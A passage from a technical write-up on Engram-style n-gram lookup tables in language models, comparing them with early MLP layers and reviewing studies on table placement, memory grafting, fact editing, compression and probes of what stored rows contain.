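| Layer 10 | worse than layer 2 | 1.544 |
| Layer 25 | (no such layer) | 1.541 |

In the Qwen Team's model, a table in layer 25 reduced the loss exactly as much as one in layer 2, and average benchmark scores were close, at 47.4% and 47.9%. A late table may help in a different way, for example by directly promoting likely next words. If so, an early table could get some of its benefit in the same way, so a lower loss is not evidence that the early table has taken over merging tokens.

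*Think Twice* (2026), a technical report on the models Logos and Praxis, describes the opposite case, in which early layers made the table redundant. Both models came to ignore their tables, and removing them was "close to free". The report explains that the first two layers already combine each token with the three before it, so the table in layer 2 had little to add. But those layers use convolutions instead of attention, so the case shows that other kinds of layer can replace the table, not that ordinary transformer layers do.

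Cheng, Guan and colleagues (2026), a different group, provide the most direct link to ordinary layers in *Memory Grafting*. They took the three million most common sequences of two to four tokens, ran each through an existing model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and stored the state at the sequence's last token. They then trained a smaller model with these states as a fixed table. The smaller model averaged 53.9% on nine benchmarks, compared with 52.4% with a table learned from scratch and 52.0% without a table.

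States from around layer 6 reduced the loss most, while states from deeper layers could increase it. An ordinary model's state from around layer 6 at the end of a sequence can therefore serve as a table entry, even for another model. This supports comparing early layers to a table without assuming that models trained with and without one work alike. The researchers suggest that early states represent words and phrases in a form the smaller model can use, while deeper states are too closely tied to the original model's processing.

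They also tried states from GLM-4.7-Flash, which raised a smaller test model's average from 45.6% to only 45.8%, compared with 47.0% for the Qwen states. Many of the GLM vectors pointed in nearly the same direction, so they were harder to tell apart. Lookup keys and useful lists of attributes both have to distinguish one sequence from another, so this result fits either explanation. Most of the common sequences also aren't names, and none of the nine benchmarks tests recall of facts about obscure entities.

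A better test would delete early MLP outputs at the last subject token in two matched models, one with a table in layer 2 and one without. If early MLPs mainly merge tokens, deleting the outputs of those after the table should harm recall less in the model that has it. Neither the Engram paper nor *Lngram* reports such an experiment.

### What the stored vectors contain

Engram uses the tokens to select rows whose contents are learned in training. The row for "michael jordan" could contain an arbitrary vector that later layers use as a key. But the words after his name are often about basketball, so training could also store "basketball" in the row. The model would then look up the name by its tokens and enrich its representation with that attribute in the same step.

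*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) describes an ordinary MLP layer in similar terms. In its idealized example, the same layer combines "Michael" and "Jordan" into a feature for the man and adds the facts associated with him. In that case, building a key and adding facts are parts of one operation, so the layer can't be classified as doing one rather than the other.

The small one-layer models described earlier give some reason to expect that Engram's rows hold attributes. Those models' trainable embeddings came to hold the attributes of their subjects, and an Engram row is much like an embedding for a sequence of tokens. But Engram-27B has many layers after its first table that could look up the attributes instead.

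Researchers have also written new facts into such tables. *EngramEdit* (2026) does this by adding a vector whenever a chosen sequence appears, leaving the original rows unchanged. In *User as Engram* (2026), recall of facts about individual users was 100% when the rows fed into a late layer, but fell to 25–31% when they fed into an early layer, because the later layers largely erased the added vector.

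A vector that simply promotes the answer therefore works poorly in an early table, which suggests that early rows normally hold something for later layers to process. But training a model from scratch, unlike a quick edit, could also teach the later layers to preserve such an answer. The model correctly answered direct questions about one of the written facts 99.2% of the time, but questions that required combining two of them only 13% of the time. *Writability and the Pathway* (2026) mentions another method whose facts sometimes failed to carry over to a new context even though the model read the same rows, so what the model recalls depends on more than the rows.

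Chen and colleagues tested how precise the stored vectors have to be by compressing them to about one bit per number. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash lost 3.9 percentage points on PopQA, about a tenth of what it lost without the table. Accuracy did not fall when they used the compressed rows only to compute the gates, so the loss came from the content that the table adds to the stream. The loss was largest for the least popular quarter of entities (6.2 points) and smallest for the most popular quarter (1.5 points). These results don't settle what the rows contain, because well-separated keys and broad attributes such as "basketball" would both survive rough compression.

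A held-out probe could come closer to settling the question, and the test would be cleaner on the table than in an ordinary model. In an ordinary model's early layers, "Michael Jordan" and "Michael Duncan" have similar states partly because they share a token. In the table, the rows for the full two-token names are unrelated unless training has made them similar. If a probe trained on some athletes' rows could predict the sport from other athletes' rows, those rows would have to share a "basketball" direction, which hashing could not have produced. Nobody seems to have published such a probe.
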